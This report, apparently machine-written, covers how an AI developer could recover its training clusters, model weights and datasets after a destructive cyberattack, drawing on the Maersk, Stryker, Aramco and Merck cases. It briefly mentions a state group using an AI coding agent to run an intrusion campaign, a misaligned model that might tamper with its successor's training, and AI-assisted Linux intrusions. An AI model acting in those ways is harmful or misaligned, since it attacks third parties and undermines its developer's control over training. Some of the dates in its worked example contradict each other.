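# Recovering an AI Company and Its Training Clusters from a Destructive Attack

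## What a destructive attack takes from an AI company, and how recovery is measured

A destructive cyberattack erases data or disables computers in a way that the owner cannot easily reverse. For an AI developer, a company that trains large AI models and sells access to them, the data at risk include the models themselves, which exist only as files of numbers. To recover, the company must find the surviving copies of its data, restore the systems that let staff log in, reinstall software on its machines and restart the interrupted training. How long this takes, and how much work staff must repeat, depends mostly on how the company prepared before the attack.

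### What there is to destroy

AI models are trained on a cluster, which consists of thousands of specialized chips in a data centre, a fast network that connects them, a scheduler that assigns jobs, and a large shared storage system that supplies the chips with data. A training run can last for months and produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. During the run, the cluster regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which training can resume. The checkpoint also holds the optimizer state, the running statistics that the training program keeps for each weight, which are needed to resume training but not to use the model.

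The company also owns datasets, which its staff have collected, filtered and sometimes paid people to write, and the code that trains models on them. It has ordinary office computers, and it runs a customer service on machines that hold finished models but nothing from the training run.

An attacker would find some of these assets much easier to destroy than others. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, most weights are in data centres, but some are still on researchers' own hardware. A released model is also stored on the machines that serve it to customers, while a half-trained one may exist only in the cluster's own storage. Research know-how is the hardest to destroy. RAND, the American policy research institute, points out that a developer can centralize its weights on secured servers, but its algorithmic insights are spread across code, documents,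 conversations and people's heads. RAND treats this as a problem because its concern is secrecy, but it helps with recovery.

The identity system is small by comparison, but losing it can stop everything else. It controls who may log in and what they may do, and is usually Microsoft's Active Directory or a cloud provider's directory. Without it, engineers cannot get into the other systems to repair them. McWhirt, Dhake and colleagues (2026) warn in *Proactive Preparation and Hardening Against Destructive Attacks* that backups of the directory's own servers may then be the only way to restore it.

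A management system is a tool that can command many machines at once, such as a device manager for laptops, a cluster scheduler or a cloud provider's console. It lets a small staff run tens of thousands of machines, and an intruder who gains control of it can command those same machines.

### Wipers, ransomware and theft

When someone copies an AI company's model weights, the company loses a secret and perhaps its lead over a rival, but it still has the weights and can continue training the same day. Ransomware encrypts the victim's files, and the criminals who planted it offer to sell the key. A wiper, which can be software or the misuse of legitimate administration tools, destroys data or disables machines with no way to reverse the damage.

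Real attacks do not always fit these definitions neatly. *A Closer Look At Wiper Malware* (2022), a bulletin from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA), notes that some wipers pose as ransomware. NotPetya, which spread around the world in 2017, displayed a ransom demand although its makers had built no way to unlock the files. Attackers also use wipers to cover their tracks after a theft. Wipers differ in how much they destroy. Some overwrite only the parts of a disk that the computer uses to start up and locate files, so the contents stay in place and a specialist may still be able to retrieve them. Others overwrite or encrypt the files themselves, along with any backups on the same machine. According to CSA, most attackers now combine the two methods, which is a reason to have someone examine a wiped disk before anyone reinstalls over it.

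Attackers can wipe a company's devices without using malicious software. In March 2026 intruders got into the Microsoft environment of Stryker, an American maker of medical technology. TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack* reports that researchers at Cisco thought it likely that the intruders had reached the console of Intune, the firm's device manager, and that they reportedly used its built-in remote wipe to reset company devices. According to AHA's *CISA urges organizations to harden endpoint management systems following Stryker cyberattack*, Stryker said it saw no indication of ransomware or malware. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), issued an alert in response about the misuse of legitimate management software in general. A virus scanner has little to detect in such an attack, because the company's own administrators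 might send the same wipe command on an ordinary day.

Ransomware and wipers require much the same recovery planning. A ransomware victim who refuses to pay, or who pays and gets a key that does not work, has to rebuild from copies, as if a wiper had destroyed the data.

### Why an attack is unlike a fault

Large clusters break often, and their operators plan for it. When a chip overheats or a disk dies, the job stops and the scheduler restarts it from the latest checkpoint. Checkpoints for this purpose are best kept beside the cluster, on storage that the chips can read quickly. This arrangement works because disks usually fail independently of each other.

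Extra copies of a dataset protect against accidental failures, but not against an attacker who can delete them all. Suppose a company keeps two copies, and each has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, from unrelated causes. The chance of losing both that year is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand, and a third copy makes it one in a million. But if one administrator account can delete all three, the chance of losing everything is roughly the chance that an attacker gets access to that account and uses it to delete them. Adding more copies under the same account doesn't lower that chance. Automatic mirroring doesn't help either, because it mirrors the deletion too.

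Attackers seek out backups. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. It describes a shift during 2025 towards "recovery denial", in which ransomware groups targeted backup systems, identity services and the consoles that manage virtual machines. They do this because a victim with good backups does not need to buy a decryption key, while one without them must, in Kutscher's words, "pay or rebuild". The definition in MITRE's *Wiper Malware*, part of a catalogue of attacks on spacecraft, also includes steps to prevent recovery, such as erasing the clean master images from which an operator would reinstall. *Cyberattack wipes cloud data at major Russian hosting provider Beget* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the company lost virtual servers and all its binary backups of them when attackers reached its management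 systems in November 2026.

Unlike a fault, an intruder can also choose when to do damage. *Russian hackers teamed up to wipe data at Ukrainian grain firm* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how one Russian-aligned group got into a Ukrainian grain company through a phishing email in July 2025 and, researchers believe, handed its access to a second group, which wiped the company's data that September. Two months is long enough to learn where an organization keeps its backups. The danger may continue after the wipe. An engineer can restore the backup immediately after a disk failure, but after an attack must first check whether the intruder still has a working password, because anything restored to that network may be wiped too.

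### Recovery point and recovery time

Two measurements describe how badly an attack has hurt a system. The recovery point is when the newest usable copy was made, and all work after that is lost. The recovery time is the time from the attack until a named service or training run works again.

Suppose a developer saves a copy of its checkpoint to separate storage every Sunday at noon, and production administrators cannot delete this "vault copy". An attacker wipes the cluster on a Thursday at noon, and the training run resumes eleven days later.

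| Date | Event | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday 1st | Last vault copy | None: everything up to here survives |
| Thursday 5th | Attack | Four days of training lost |
| Monday 16th | Run resumes from Sunday's copy | Eleven days of outage |
| Friday 20th | Run is back where it stood on the 5th | Four days spent repeating lost work |

The run lost the four days of work done before the attack, from Sunday the 5th to Thursday the 9th, and another eleven days to the outage, which lasted until Monday the 20th. It restarts on the 20th from where it was on the 5th, so it is fifteen days late if the cluster returns at full speed. At half speed, repeating the four lost days of work takes eight days, so the run is nineteen days late by the time it has redone that work, and the delay is still growing.

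Keeping the two numbers separate is useful because different measures reduce each one. Copying checkpoints every hour would have saved this developer almost four of the fifteen days, and halving the rebuild time would have saved five and a half. Each system also has its own pair of numbers. The customer service might be back within days while the training run waits for the storage system, and a company that announces it has "recovered" may mean only that its customer service is back.

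The word "usable" in the definition is a strict condition, because an intruder may have been present when the copy was made. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the median intruder had been inside for 14 days before anyone noticed, and for 122 days in cases of espionage and of North Korean IT workers. Those figures cover intrusions of every kind, and a destructive attacker in a hurry may take far less time. But an intruder who had been inside for two weeks would already have been present when Sunday's copy went into the vault. If that copy is of an identity system, it may contain accounts that the intruder created, and restoring it would let the intruder back in. If it is of a model, someone has to check that the weights are unaltered. If Sunday's copy is unsafe and the newest clean one is two weeks older, the lost work grows from four days to eighteen.

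Planners more often see these terms as objectives, abbreviated RPO and RTO. NIST, the US standards agency, defines the recovery point objective in its glossary entry *RPO* as the point in time to which an organization must recover its data after an outage. Its entry *RTO* defines the recovery time objective as the length of time that a system's components can spend in recovery before the organization's mission suffers. Both objectives describe what the organization needs, but they don't show whether it can meet those needs. The developer in the example might well have had a written objective of 24 hours on the day it lost four days' work. McWhirt and colleagues therefore advise companies to rehearse a complete restoration from isolated backups and check both objectives against the result.

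### Who might do it

State services have the longest record of destructive attacks. Western intelligence agencies link Sandworm, the group behind NotPetya and the second group at the grain company, to Russian military intelligence, The Record reports. The security firm Check Point attributed the Stryker attack to a group with ties to Iran. McWhirt and colleagues expect fear of reprisal to limit such attacks to a few selected occasions. Whether an attack on an AI company would be one of them is a matter of judgement. In *AI Integrity*, a report on tampering with AI models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) thought state sabotage of AI unlikely for the time being, because the United States and China were not in an urgent race and AI was not yet instrumental in developing weapons. They expected this to change as AI became central to weapons. Both conditions could change faster than a company can build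 a backup system. Banerjee and Aarne also called attacks that slow development through the training infrastructure "quite plausible", though outside their subject.

Criminals want money, and an irreversible wipe earns them none directly, but they have learned that stopping a company's work puts more pressure on it than stealing its files. Stanciuc (2026), in *Attacks on US firms have moved from stealing data to stopping production*, draws that pattern from Reuters' running tally of the year's breaches. Many of the attackers got in by deceiving people, often a contractor's staff.

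Insiders already have the access that outside attackers must steal. According to public reports, which CSA repeats with some caution, an employee with privileged access released Shamoon, the wiper malware that struck the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012.

Automated attackers are the newest threat. In November 2025 the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent to carry out most of an intrusion campaign against roughly 30 organizations, according to Intelligize's *Use of Anthropic’s Tools in Cyberattack Sounds Alarm for AI Risk*. The group was spying and wiped nothing. Kutscher did not regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused the breaches, and Stanciuc found in August 2026 that almost none of the year's corporate cases had involved exotic techniques. But an agent that can reach a company's secrets can presumably also reach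 its backups. Banerjee and Aarne also count the developer's own models as potential attackers, because a misaligned model, one with goals its developer did not intend, might tamper with the training of its successor.

### Secret, unaltered, available

Security specialists divide their work into three goals: confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping it unaltered), and availability (keeping data and the systems that use it ready for use). Stolen weights are a failure of confidentiality, a hidden backdoor in a model is a failure of integrity, and an attack that wipes data causes a failure of availability. The goals can conflict, because every extra copy that makes a model harder to destroy must also be protected from theft.

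Published work on AI security has dealt mainly with theft. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's report on securing model weights, said in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that the report looked specifically at confidentiality. Banerjee and Aarne wrote their work to fill the gap on integrity. They regard availability as already well protected, because outages cost revenue and annoy customers, which gives companies a strong commercial reason to prevent them.

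That common view is sound for ordinary outages but much weaker for total loss. Banerjee and Aarne's example of a threat to availability is a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a data centre with traffic. When the flood stops, every disk is still intact. Revenue also depends on the service that answers customers, while a half-finished training run has no customers. And hour-long outages happen often enough to show up in a company's accounts, but the people who set the budget may never have experienced a total loss.

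Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, gives a more general reason for doubt. A company that tightens security on its own slows its research and products now to avoid a later, uncertain harm, and people are poor at planning for the long term. He is writing mostly about theft, but this argument applies fully to a wipe. His observation that a hacked company may suffer no consequences because the public never finds out does not carry over, since it is hard to imagine the public not noticing that a company's service has vanished. Companies tend to take precautions after a loss, and *Strikes on 20-petaflop supercomputers ignite foreign cloud migration* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports at least one example. The Russian cloud provider Yandex changed its default backup settings after drone strikes had destroyed 2.84% of its customers' data.

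Neither side of this argument has measured how well AI developers could recover, and the uptime figures that companies publish are of little use for judging it. A company that promises 99.9% uptime can have just under nine hours of outage a year. It can keep that promise for years without having a single backup that would survive a wipe.

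## How companies rebuilt after state wiper attacks

The best evidence about rebuilding comes from outside the AI industry. A shipping line, a drug company, an oil producer and a maker of surgical equipment each lost tens of thousands of computers in attacks that governments or security firms have tied to Russia or Iran. All four are still in business. Their published recovery times range from nine days to five months, and much of that range comes from differing definitions of "recovered".

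### Maersk, June 2017

The Danish company A.P. Moller-Maersk handled about 18% of the world's container shipping in 2017. On 27 June that year, NotPetya entered its Ukrainian operations through a local tax program, then spread to its offices around the world. *Cyberattack* (Wesley, Dau and Roth, 2019), a business-school case built from published accounts, describes monitoring screens in the London office turning red while laptops restarted by themselves. Administrators took nearly half an hour to understand what they were seeing, then began shouting at people to unplug their machines. Email and telephones had already failed, so staff spread the warning by WhatsApp and personal phone, and shutting down the whole network took more than two hours. Adam Banks, who ordered the shutdown, remembers it taking six to eight hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk's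 Former CISO* (2025). His order came too late, and only eight of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office still worked.

Maersk lost its Windows machines, both office PCs and critical servers. Its Linux machines, mainframes and storage network (the shared disks on which servers keep their data) were not infected. Most of its ships were disconnected at the time and could sail without head office. Wesley and colleagues also credit the company with good backup practice, because it copied its data every few days and kept the copies offline at several sites. Most of the business data therefore survived, except what staff had saved only on their own PCs. But the recovery team had no catalogue of the backups, because the index was on an infected server.

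The backups also left out Maersk's 150 domain controllers, the servers that run Active Directory. If one controller failed, staff could restore it from any of the others, but NotPetya wiped all of them on the same morning except one that had no power.

Wesley and colleagues place the surviving copy in Ghana. Sending its contents over the slow connection there would have taken days, and going online would have exposed the last copy to infection, so staff in London asked for the disk itself. Nobody in the Ghana office had a British visa, so an employee had to carry the disk to Nigeria and hand it to a colleague who would take it to London. Banks instead places the server in Lagos, where a 48-hour power cut had switched it off, and says the corporate jet collected both the local administrator and the disk. Both accounts involve Nigeria, which may be how one turned into the other. In both accounts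 the copy survived by accident, which is the point that matters to a planner. Banks thinks it saved Maersk as much as four weeks.

Tens of thousands of PCs were still unusable. Banks had telephoned Microsoft's chief executive for help, and Microsoft broke the encryption, but someone would have had to unlock each machine separately. Banks chose instead to put a fresh copy of Windows on every machine, which he believes saved eight to ten days. The first plan was to send the new installation to the offices on USB sticks, but no shop had enough of them. Microsoft, IBM and the consultancy Deloitte then sent the files over their own networks to their local offices, where people copied them on to sticks. Sales and support staff learned to set up PCs so that the technical staff could do the other work.

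Banks counts 2,000 people in his own team and another 10,000 from Deloitte and IBM. Deloitte puts its own team at just over 130, so if Banks's figure is right, almost all of the 10,000 came from outside Deloitte. Deloitte's specialists also analyzed the malware within hours of arriving, to keep rebuilt machines from being reinfected.

Meanwhile, Maersk's staff took bookings by hand, although customers normally placed 90% of their orders online. They stuck notes on packages, tracked them in Excel and talked to each other over WhatsApp. Maersk closed its terminal in Los Angeles, and more than 800 trucks queued outside the one in New Jersey. Even so, Shepherd's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack* puts the fall in volume at only about 20%, and the cost at $250–300 million. Sources disagree about what that sum covers. Wesley and colleagues describe $300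 million of expenses and lost earnings, while Deloitte calls it lost revenue. Banks puts the cost of the attack and the recovery at $700 million, excluding lost revenue. He gave that figure eight years later without a breakdown, so it may include improvements that Maersk made after the emergency.

In 2016, Maersk's senior system administrators warned that the company was running servers on Windows 2000, which Microsoft no longer supported. Management approved an upgrade, but the administrators never carried it out. Wesley and colleagues report that the administrators' bonuses depended on uptime and that installing upgrades earned them nothing.

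### Ten days, five weeks or three months

Jim Hagemann Snabe, Maersk's chairman, told the World Economic Forum at Davos in January 2018 that the company had installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. He said the job would normally take six months. That is 4,500 PCs and 400 servers a day. The PC rate is believable because Maersk had its sales force setting up PCs with USB sticks. The server rate is harder to accept. Deloitte describes a joint team that checked the security of all new servers and got through just over 1,200 in ten days. At that rate, 4,000 servers would take about 33 days.

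That is very close to Deloitte's own figure of five weeks for the whole job. But Deloitte's case study applies the five weeks to Maersk's "core IT capability", including more than 60,000 laptops and the server infrastructure, while its *Delivering sustainable transformation* applies them to the "entire technology estate". Maersk's message to customers on 25 July, which Wesley and colleagues reprint, supports the narrower claim. By then, four weeks after the attack, the website was fully functional and most global applications were running. Staff were still working on local invoicing, and Maersk warned that customers in some places might get inconsistent data and slow replies. Banks says the business needed three months to come fully back online.

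Nine days, another well-known figure, also has two meanings. Deloitte gives it as the time needed to restart a highly automated port terminal, while a claim attributed to Banks is that Maersk took nine days to recover Active Directory. If the directory did take that long, few of the 2,500 applications can have been in ordinary use on day ten, because hardly anyone could have logged in to them before then. Snabe's ten days would then be the time Maersk took to reinstall software on its machines, many of which were not yet in use.

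The accounts are consistent if the directory, the first terminal and most of the PCs came back around 6 July, most global applications by 25 July, the core servers by about 1 August and the last local systems in late September. The ten-day figure covers only the fastest step, so it is a poor benchmark for the whole recovery. Banks estimated that the whole recovery could have taken up to four weeks longer without the power cut in West Africa.

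### Stryker, March 2026

The attackers apparently wiped Stryker's devices through the company's own device management system. Mishcon de Reya's *Stryker taken down by Iran-linked wiper attack* (2026), a law firm's summary of the press coverage, relays reports from employees in four countries whose Windows computers and phones reset in the middle of the night. Some lost the contents of personal phones they had enrolled to read company email.

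Handala, the group that claimed the attack on Stryker, said it had erased more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices. Mishcon de Reya at one point states this number as fact, but it comes from the attackers, who had reason to exaggerate. It would mean nearly four devices for each of Stryker's roughly 53,000 employees. Chief executive Kevin Lobo told investors that the attack had wiped 40,000 laptops, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. Lobo was counting only laptops, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict.

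The wipe stopped ordering, manufacturing and shipping. On 12 March, Stryker (2026) told the US securities regulator that all three were still disrupted. Bloomberg's *Stryker Shipping Still Down in Attack Claimed by Pro-Iran Group* (2026) reported the same day that staff could see orders placed before the attack but could not ship them. By day four, according to Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026), sales representatives were taking orders by hand where they could, and the company had decided to restore the systems for customers, ordering and shipping first. On day eight it acknowledged that some surgeries had been postponed because custom-made implants were late. By day twelve it was bringing critical production lines back.

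MassDevice reports that electronic ordering and most manufacturing returned in late March. MarketBeat's *Stryker Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* reports that production had stopped for almost three weeks, and Lobo told investors that the whole manufacturing network was running again in the week of 1 April. Stryker's *Form 8-K/A* (2026), filed on 9 April (day 29), carries the most legal weight. It confirms that manufacturing was fully operational and that Stryker had restored its commercial, ordering and distribution systems. The filing describes their status on that date, so some of those systems may have come back well before it.

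For the first few days, Stryker told customers that it had found no malware. On 23 March, when its staff had been restoring systems for more than a week, it said that it and outside investigators had found a malicious file that the intruders used to run commands and hide their activity. The file could not spread, and Stryker still considered the attack contained. A recovery schedule needs some spare time for such discoveries, since a worse one could force the team to start again.

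In the same filing, Stryker called the effect on first-quarter results material. Sales grew 2.6% that quarter, compared with 10% to nearly 12% in each quarter of 2025. Stryker gave no total for the shortfall, but an analyst at one bank estimated it at about $317 million against forecasts. The company kept its forecast for the year because it expected most of the business to be delayed rather than lost. A hospital that postpones a hip replacement, for example, usually still buys the implant. Stryker (2026) reported growth of 9.4% for the second quarter.

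### Saudi Aramco and Merck

Shamoon struck Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, on 15 August 2012. On 26 August the company announced that it had cleaned about 30,000 workstations and restored its main internal network services, but it was still restricting remote access. Oil production ran on separate networks and continued throughout. Chris Kubecka, a security consultant who worked for the company afterwards, told CNN in 2015 that restoring everything took about five months. Kubecka also described company representatives flying to factories in Southeast Asia to buy 50,000 hard drives straight off the production line. This is one person's recollection, but a shortage of drives is plausible, and Maersk had a smaller shortage of USB sticks.

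NotPetya reached Merck, the American drug company, on the same day as Maersk. It infected more than 40,000 machines, according to a New Jersey court that later heard Merck's insurance claim. In its results statement of 28 July 2017, 31 days after the attack, Merck said it had largely restored packaging and partly restored formulation, the step that turns ingredients into finished medicines, but was not yet producing any bulk active ingredient. It kept shipping products throughout, and later estimated its lost sales for 2017 at about $260 million.

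| Company | Destroyed | Survived | Days to first service | Days to full service | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco, 2012 | About 30,000 workstations | Oil production networks | 11 (main internal network) | About 150, by a consultant's account | Replacement hard drives |
| Maersk, 2017 | About 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs | Linux machines, mainframes, storage network, offline backups, one domain controller | 9 (a port terminal) | 28 for most global applications, about 90 for everything | Active Directory, then the servers |
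| Merck, 2017 | More than 40,000 machines | Outside manufacturers | 31 or fewer (packaging) | More than 31 | Production of bulk ingredients |
| Stryker, 2026 | 40,000 laptops (the attackers claim 200,000 devices) | Medical products, systems in Amazon's and Google's clouds | 12 or fewer (critical production lines) | About 21 for factories, 29 or fewer for ordering and distribution | Not published |

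Three of the four companies had at least one important system working within two weeks. Maersk and Saudi Aramco took at least ten times as long to restore full service as to get their first important systems working. Stryker finished sooner, perhaps because a remote reset leaves a working computer that only needs to be set up again, whereas NotPetya left machines that would not start.

### Who gets to tell the story

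All these durations come from companies that recovered, and several come from people with an interest in promoting themselves or their firms. Snabe was speaking to other executives at Davos. Deloitte's pages are marketing for the firm. Banks tells his story at trade conferences, where he can cite the World Economic Forum's view of Maersk as a model of recovery. Stryker's filings are better evidence, because false statements to investors carry legal penalties, but the filings cover the harm to the business and include almost nothing about how engineers repaired the damage.

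Maersk found a spare domain controller, and its chairman spoke about the recovery at Davos. A company that never found one has less reason to publicize its recovery. The companies in the table also had unusual resources. Maersk had revenue of $27 billion in the year before the attack, a corporate jet and direct phone access to the heads of Microsoft and IBM. The companies' backups also survived at least in part, unlike the Russian hosting company Beget's backups of its customers' servers. A company that is claiming on its insurance or explaining a bad quarter does have a reason to stress the damage. On balance, though, the table probably shows faster recoveries than usual, and planners should treat its figures as closer to the best case than to the average.

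### From Windows offices to Linux clusters

These attackers mostly wiped Windows machines, while training clusters run Linux. Maersk's Linux machines were unaffected, and Stryker told customers that certain Linux-based products were "not susceptible to this specific attack vector". An AI developer might conclude that its clusters are fairly safe and that it only needs to worry about its laptops.

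NotPetya spared Linux systems because its makers had built it to exploit Windows. Stryker says its other systems survived because they were separate from its corporate Microsoft environment, and that this was true of both its Linux products and the services it ran in Amazon's and Google's clouds. One of those services used Microsoft's cloud directory for its logins and still kept working. If Stryker's administrators had controlled all of these systems from one console with one set of accounts, running a different operating system would have given little protection.

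Attackers are also getting quicker on Linux. *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026), a Microsoft investigation published on 1 December 2026, describes a break-in at an internet provider by intruders using an AI-based tool designed for authorized security testing. They were querying subscriber records about seven minutes after the first command Microsoft could recover, and they placed malicious files on three neighbouring servers within 13 minutes (The Hacker News, 2026, *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers*). When something failed, they adjusted and tried again, often within minutes, and they pursued several tasks at once. The operation lasted only a few hours (Geller, 2026, *Attackers use AI to target Linux systems at key firms*), and Microsoft described seven other attacks that probably used AI,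 on targets including governments, retailers and railways.

These findings show that Linux servers are neither too obscure nor too difficult to attack quickly. They are weaker evidence about destruction, because the published accounts describe intruders who read data and spread to other machines but don't mention wiping. Microsoft also could not tell how the human operator and the AI divided the work. Three servers in 13 minutes is slow compared with NotPetya, which Wesley and colleagues say destroyed a Ukrainian bank's entire network in 45 seconds. At three servers every 13 minutes, an intruder would need 30 days to get through a cluster of 10,000 machines. A real intruder would speed up, but the quick way to wipe a cluster is through a management system, which is how Handala wiped Stryker's laptops. In December 2023 attackers wiped thousands of virtual servers as well as PCs at Kyivstar,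 Ukraine's largest mobile operator, which took about eight days to restore its services.

Maersk's storage and mainframes survived by luck, because they were different from everything around them. An AI developer might not have that protection. In a training cluster, the compute, storage and login servers commonly all run Linux, and the same small team often administers them. An attack designed for that environment might wipe every machine in the building, and the developer's office laptops could be its best-preserved computers.

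Reinstallation, however, should be easier for a cluster. Maersk had to deliver software to PCs in more than 120 countries and find somebody in each office to plug in a USB stick. A cluster's machines are in a few buildings, are nearly identical, and can usually load their software over the network. If the system that distributes the software survives, or the company can rebuild it from a clean copy, the cluster's operators could reasonably hope to beat 4,500 machines a day.

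Data would be the harder part to recover. Maersk's directory fitted on one disk that an employee could carry on to an aeroplane, but a large model's training data would not. An AI developer would also find it harder to get outside help. Maersk brought in thousands of people and borrowed cloud engineers from companies that NotPetya had not hit. Many people can set up a Windows laptop, but few have run a cluster with tens of thousands of AI chips, and many of them work for the victim's competitors.

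The financial results of the shipping and medical companies are an even worse guide for an AI developer than their timetables. Maersk kept about 80% of its volume with paper, Excel and WhatsApp, and Stryker's sales representatives took orders by hand. Nobody can train a model by hand, so a run makes no progress until its cluster, or a substitute, is working. Catching up is also harder. Stryker planned extra shifts to clear its backlog, but a training cluster already runs day and night, so an AI company can make up the lost computing only by renting more chips.

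Some of Maersk's problems had nothing to do with Windows. Its emergency team needed to ask staff at 150 sites whether a domain controller had survived, but the attack had taken down the personnel database that held the contact details. It had also taken down the index of the backups. Soon after briefing the chief executive, Banks had his assistant write telephone numbers on a sheet of paper.

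## Listing what must survive and what can be remade

Maersk had good backups of its business data but none of its directory. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by protecting its model weights and forgetting the small files that make them usable. Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) warns that policymakers can easily fixate on one AI data component at a time, such as training data around 2017 and model weights more recently. Recovery planners can do the same. According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, NIST asks organizations in the draft to maintain protected, regularly tested backups of critical AI assets. To follow that advice, a developer first has to decide which of its assets are critical.

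### The inventory

Developers that publish their work have already written good checklists of what to protect. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open Swiss models, lists the final models, checkpoints from each stage of later training, the training code, the datasets, pairs of answers that teach the model which one to prefer, the evaluation software, and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces a model reads. The Apertus team could download all of this again after a wipe, unless the attacker had also got into its accounts on the hosting sites. A company that keeps its models secret has the same kinds of files but usually no public copy of them.

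| Asset | After a wipe | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Released weights | Copy them back from serving machines | The attacker may have wiped those too |
| Unreleased weights | Repeat the training | Gives a similar model, not the same one |
| Optimizer state | Repeat the run up to the same point | Costs as much as the lost part of the run |
| Raw datasets | Download public data, request licensed data again | Web pages change and disappear |
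| Filtered datasets | Filter the raw data again | Needs the raw data, the code and any models used as filters |
| Human feedback | Gone | New raters will give different answers |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | Rewrite them | Slow, skilled work |
| Training code and configurations | Copy them back from engineers' laptops, or rewrite them | Laptops may hold old versions |
| Experiment records | Gone | Staff must repeat the experiments that matter |
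| Evaluation sets | Download the public ones | Private ones are gone, and new tests break the comparison with old scores |
| Software images | Download the parts and rebuild | Needs a list of exact versions |
| Secrets | Issue new ones | Nobody can reissue the keys that decrypt the backups |

Repeating a training run does not reproduce the same model. Chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, and the resulting rounding differences accumulate. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), a study of small language models, reports that its results are not bit-identical across devices, even with the recorded configurations. A developer that retrained a model that customers already used would have to repeat the safety tests, and some customers' software would no longer work as before.

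The same study illustrates how much time experiment records can save. Anyone with its saved results can recompute every reported statistic in minutes on an ordinary processor. Starting again from the text takes 10 to 11 hours of training per model on one AI chip, plus 1.5 to 6 hours to run the tokenizer. A large developer's experiments use far more computing than that, and many of them fail. If the records of failed experiments are lost, colleagues may repeat them.

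These records are also awkward to back up. Bacula Systems, which sells backup software, points out that experiment-tracking tools keep settings and results in a database and the model files in a separate store. If staff restore the database from Tuesday's copy and the files from Sunday's, the database will list models whose files are missing.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a program scores the results. An environment contains the task, the simulated software or files that the model works on, and the scoring program. Most of this is code and takes up little space, but it may represent years of work. Contractors who wrote some of the environments may still have copies, which a planner should check before an attack.

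Staff should replace nearly all secrets (passwords, access keys and certificates) after an attack, because the intruder may have copied them. But the keys that decrypt the backups must survive, because the backups are useless if those keys existed only on systems that the attacker wiped.

### Hidden dependencies

After a wipe, staff may be unable to remake an asset that they could normally remake, because what they need to make it is also gone. For example, developers often use one model to write training text for the next. If that text is lost, they can produce more only if the older model survives, and the new text will differ from the old because models choose their words partly at random. *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation* (2026) used data from a synthetic source that had no version number, so it recorded a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the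 contents of the files, and says this made the exact data recoverable. That holds only while somebody still has a copy, because a hash can confirm that a copy is the right one but can't be used to rebuild the data.

Rebuilding a model also depends on what survives from its earlier training stages. Instella-MoE, an open model with 16 billion parameters, went through six stages: pre-training on general text, mid-training, an extension to longer documents, two rounds of learning from example answers and preferences, and reinforcement learning. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) says that its developers released a checkpoint from every stage. If they lost the final model, they could repeat the last stage alone. A developer that had kept only the final model and then lost it would have to start from the beginning. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption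 and Rule Learning* (2026) warns of a similar problem on a small scale. The toolkit's training steps change a model in place, so rerunning one step out of order does not restore the earlier state.

A checkpoint needs its tokenizer, a compatible version of the training code and, ideally, the data order. The tokenizer gives each piece of text a number, and the model has learned only from those numbers, so it produces nonsense with the wrong tokenizer. The training code describes how the checkpoint's billions of values fit together. Losing the data order, the record of which documents the run has already used, is less serious. The run can continue, but it will repeat some documents and may skip others, and engineers can no longer reproduce it exactly. All three take up very little space compared with the checkpoint, so there is no good reason to store it without them.

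Even careful researchers leave gaps in such records. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) has a table of the software and files behind its results, with some entries marked "not recorded". The team loaded its starting models through a tool that substituted its own compressed versions, and nobody recorded their revisions, so downloading the models again might give different files. *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that one of its datasets can be reconstructed from saved inputs and code, but that there is no complete list of the software versions used. The study of tiny recursive models has such a list, with 129 packages for work that ran on a single chip.

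Code and weights don't record the full history of a large training run. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), which describes the training of a 120-billion-parameter model, distinguishes between the public weights and tokenizer, the released code, and the logs, checkpoints and session records that its developers kept internally. The internal records show how the model was developed in more detail than the code can. An engineer with only the public files could use the model and follow the recipe, but might not know what the original team adjusted along the way.

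TechTarget recommends versioning every layer together, including the data, the weights, the definitions of the processing steps and the records of what each item was derived from. Guidance from the US National Security Agency and its allies, as summarized in TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*, recommends hashes, digital signatures and lineage tracking for data. Staff should store the hashes away from the files, because an intruder who can alter a file can usually also alter a hash stored beside it.

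Min and Kwak (2026), in *Rethinking Ransomware Protection Targets for AI Systems*, go further and argue that restoring a model's files does not guarantee that it will behave as before. This is too pessimistic for an exact copy from before the intrusion, which should behave almost identically when run with the same software and settings. But the warning applies if the intruder tampered with the model before the backup, or if staff restore the weights without the safety filters and standing instructions used with them. Those filters and instructions therefore belong in the inventory with the code.

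To find the dependencies, staff can list beside each asset everything they would need to remake it. The company must then protect either the asset or everything on its list. If an asset can't be remade from anything else, as with human feedback, the company must protect the asset itself.

### Copies that exist anyway

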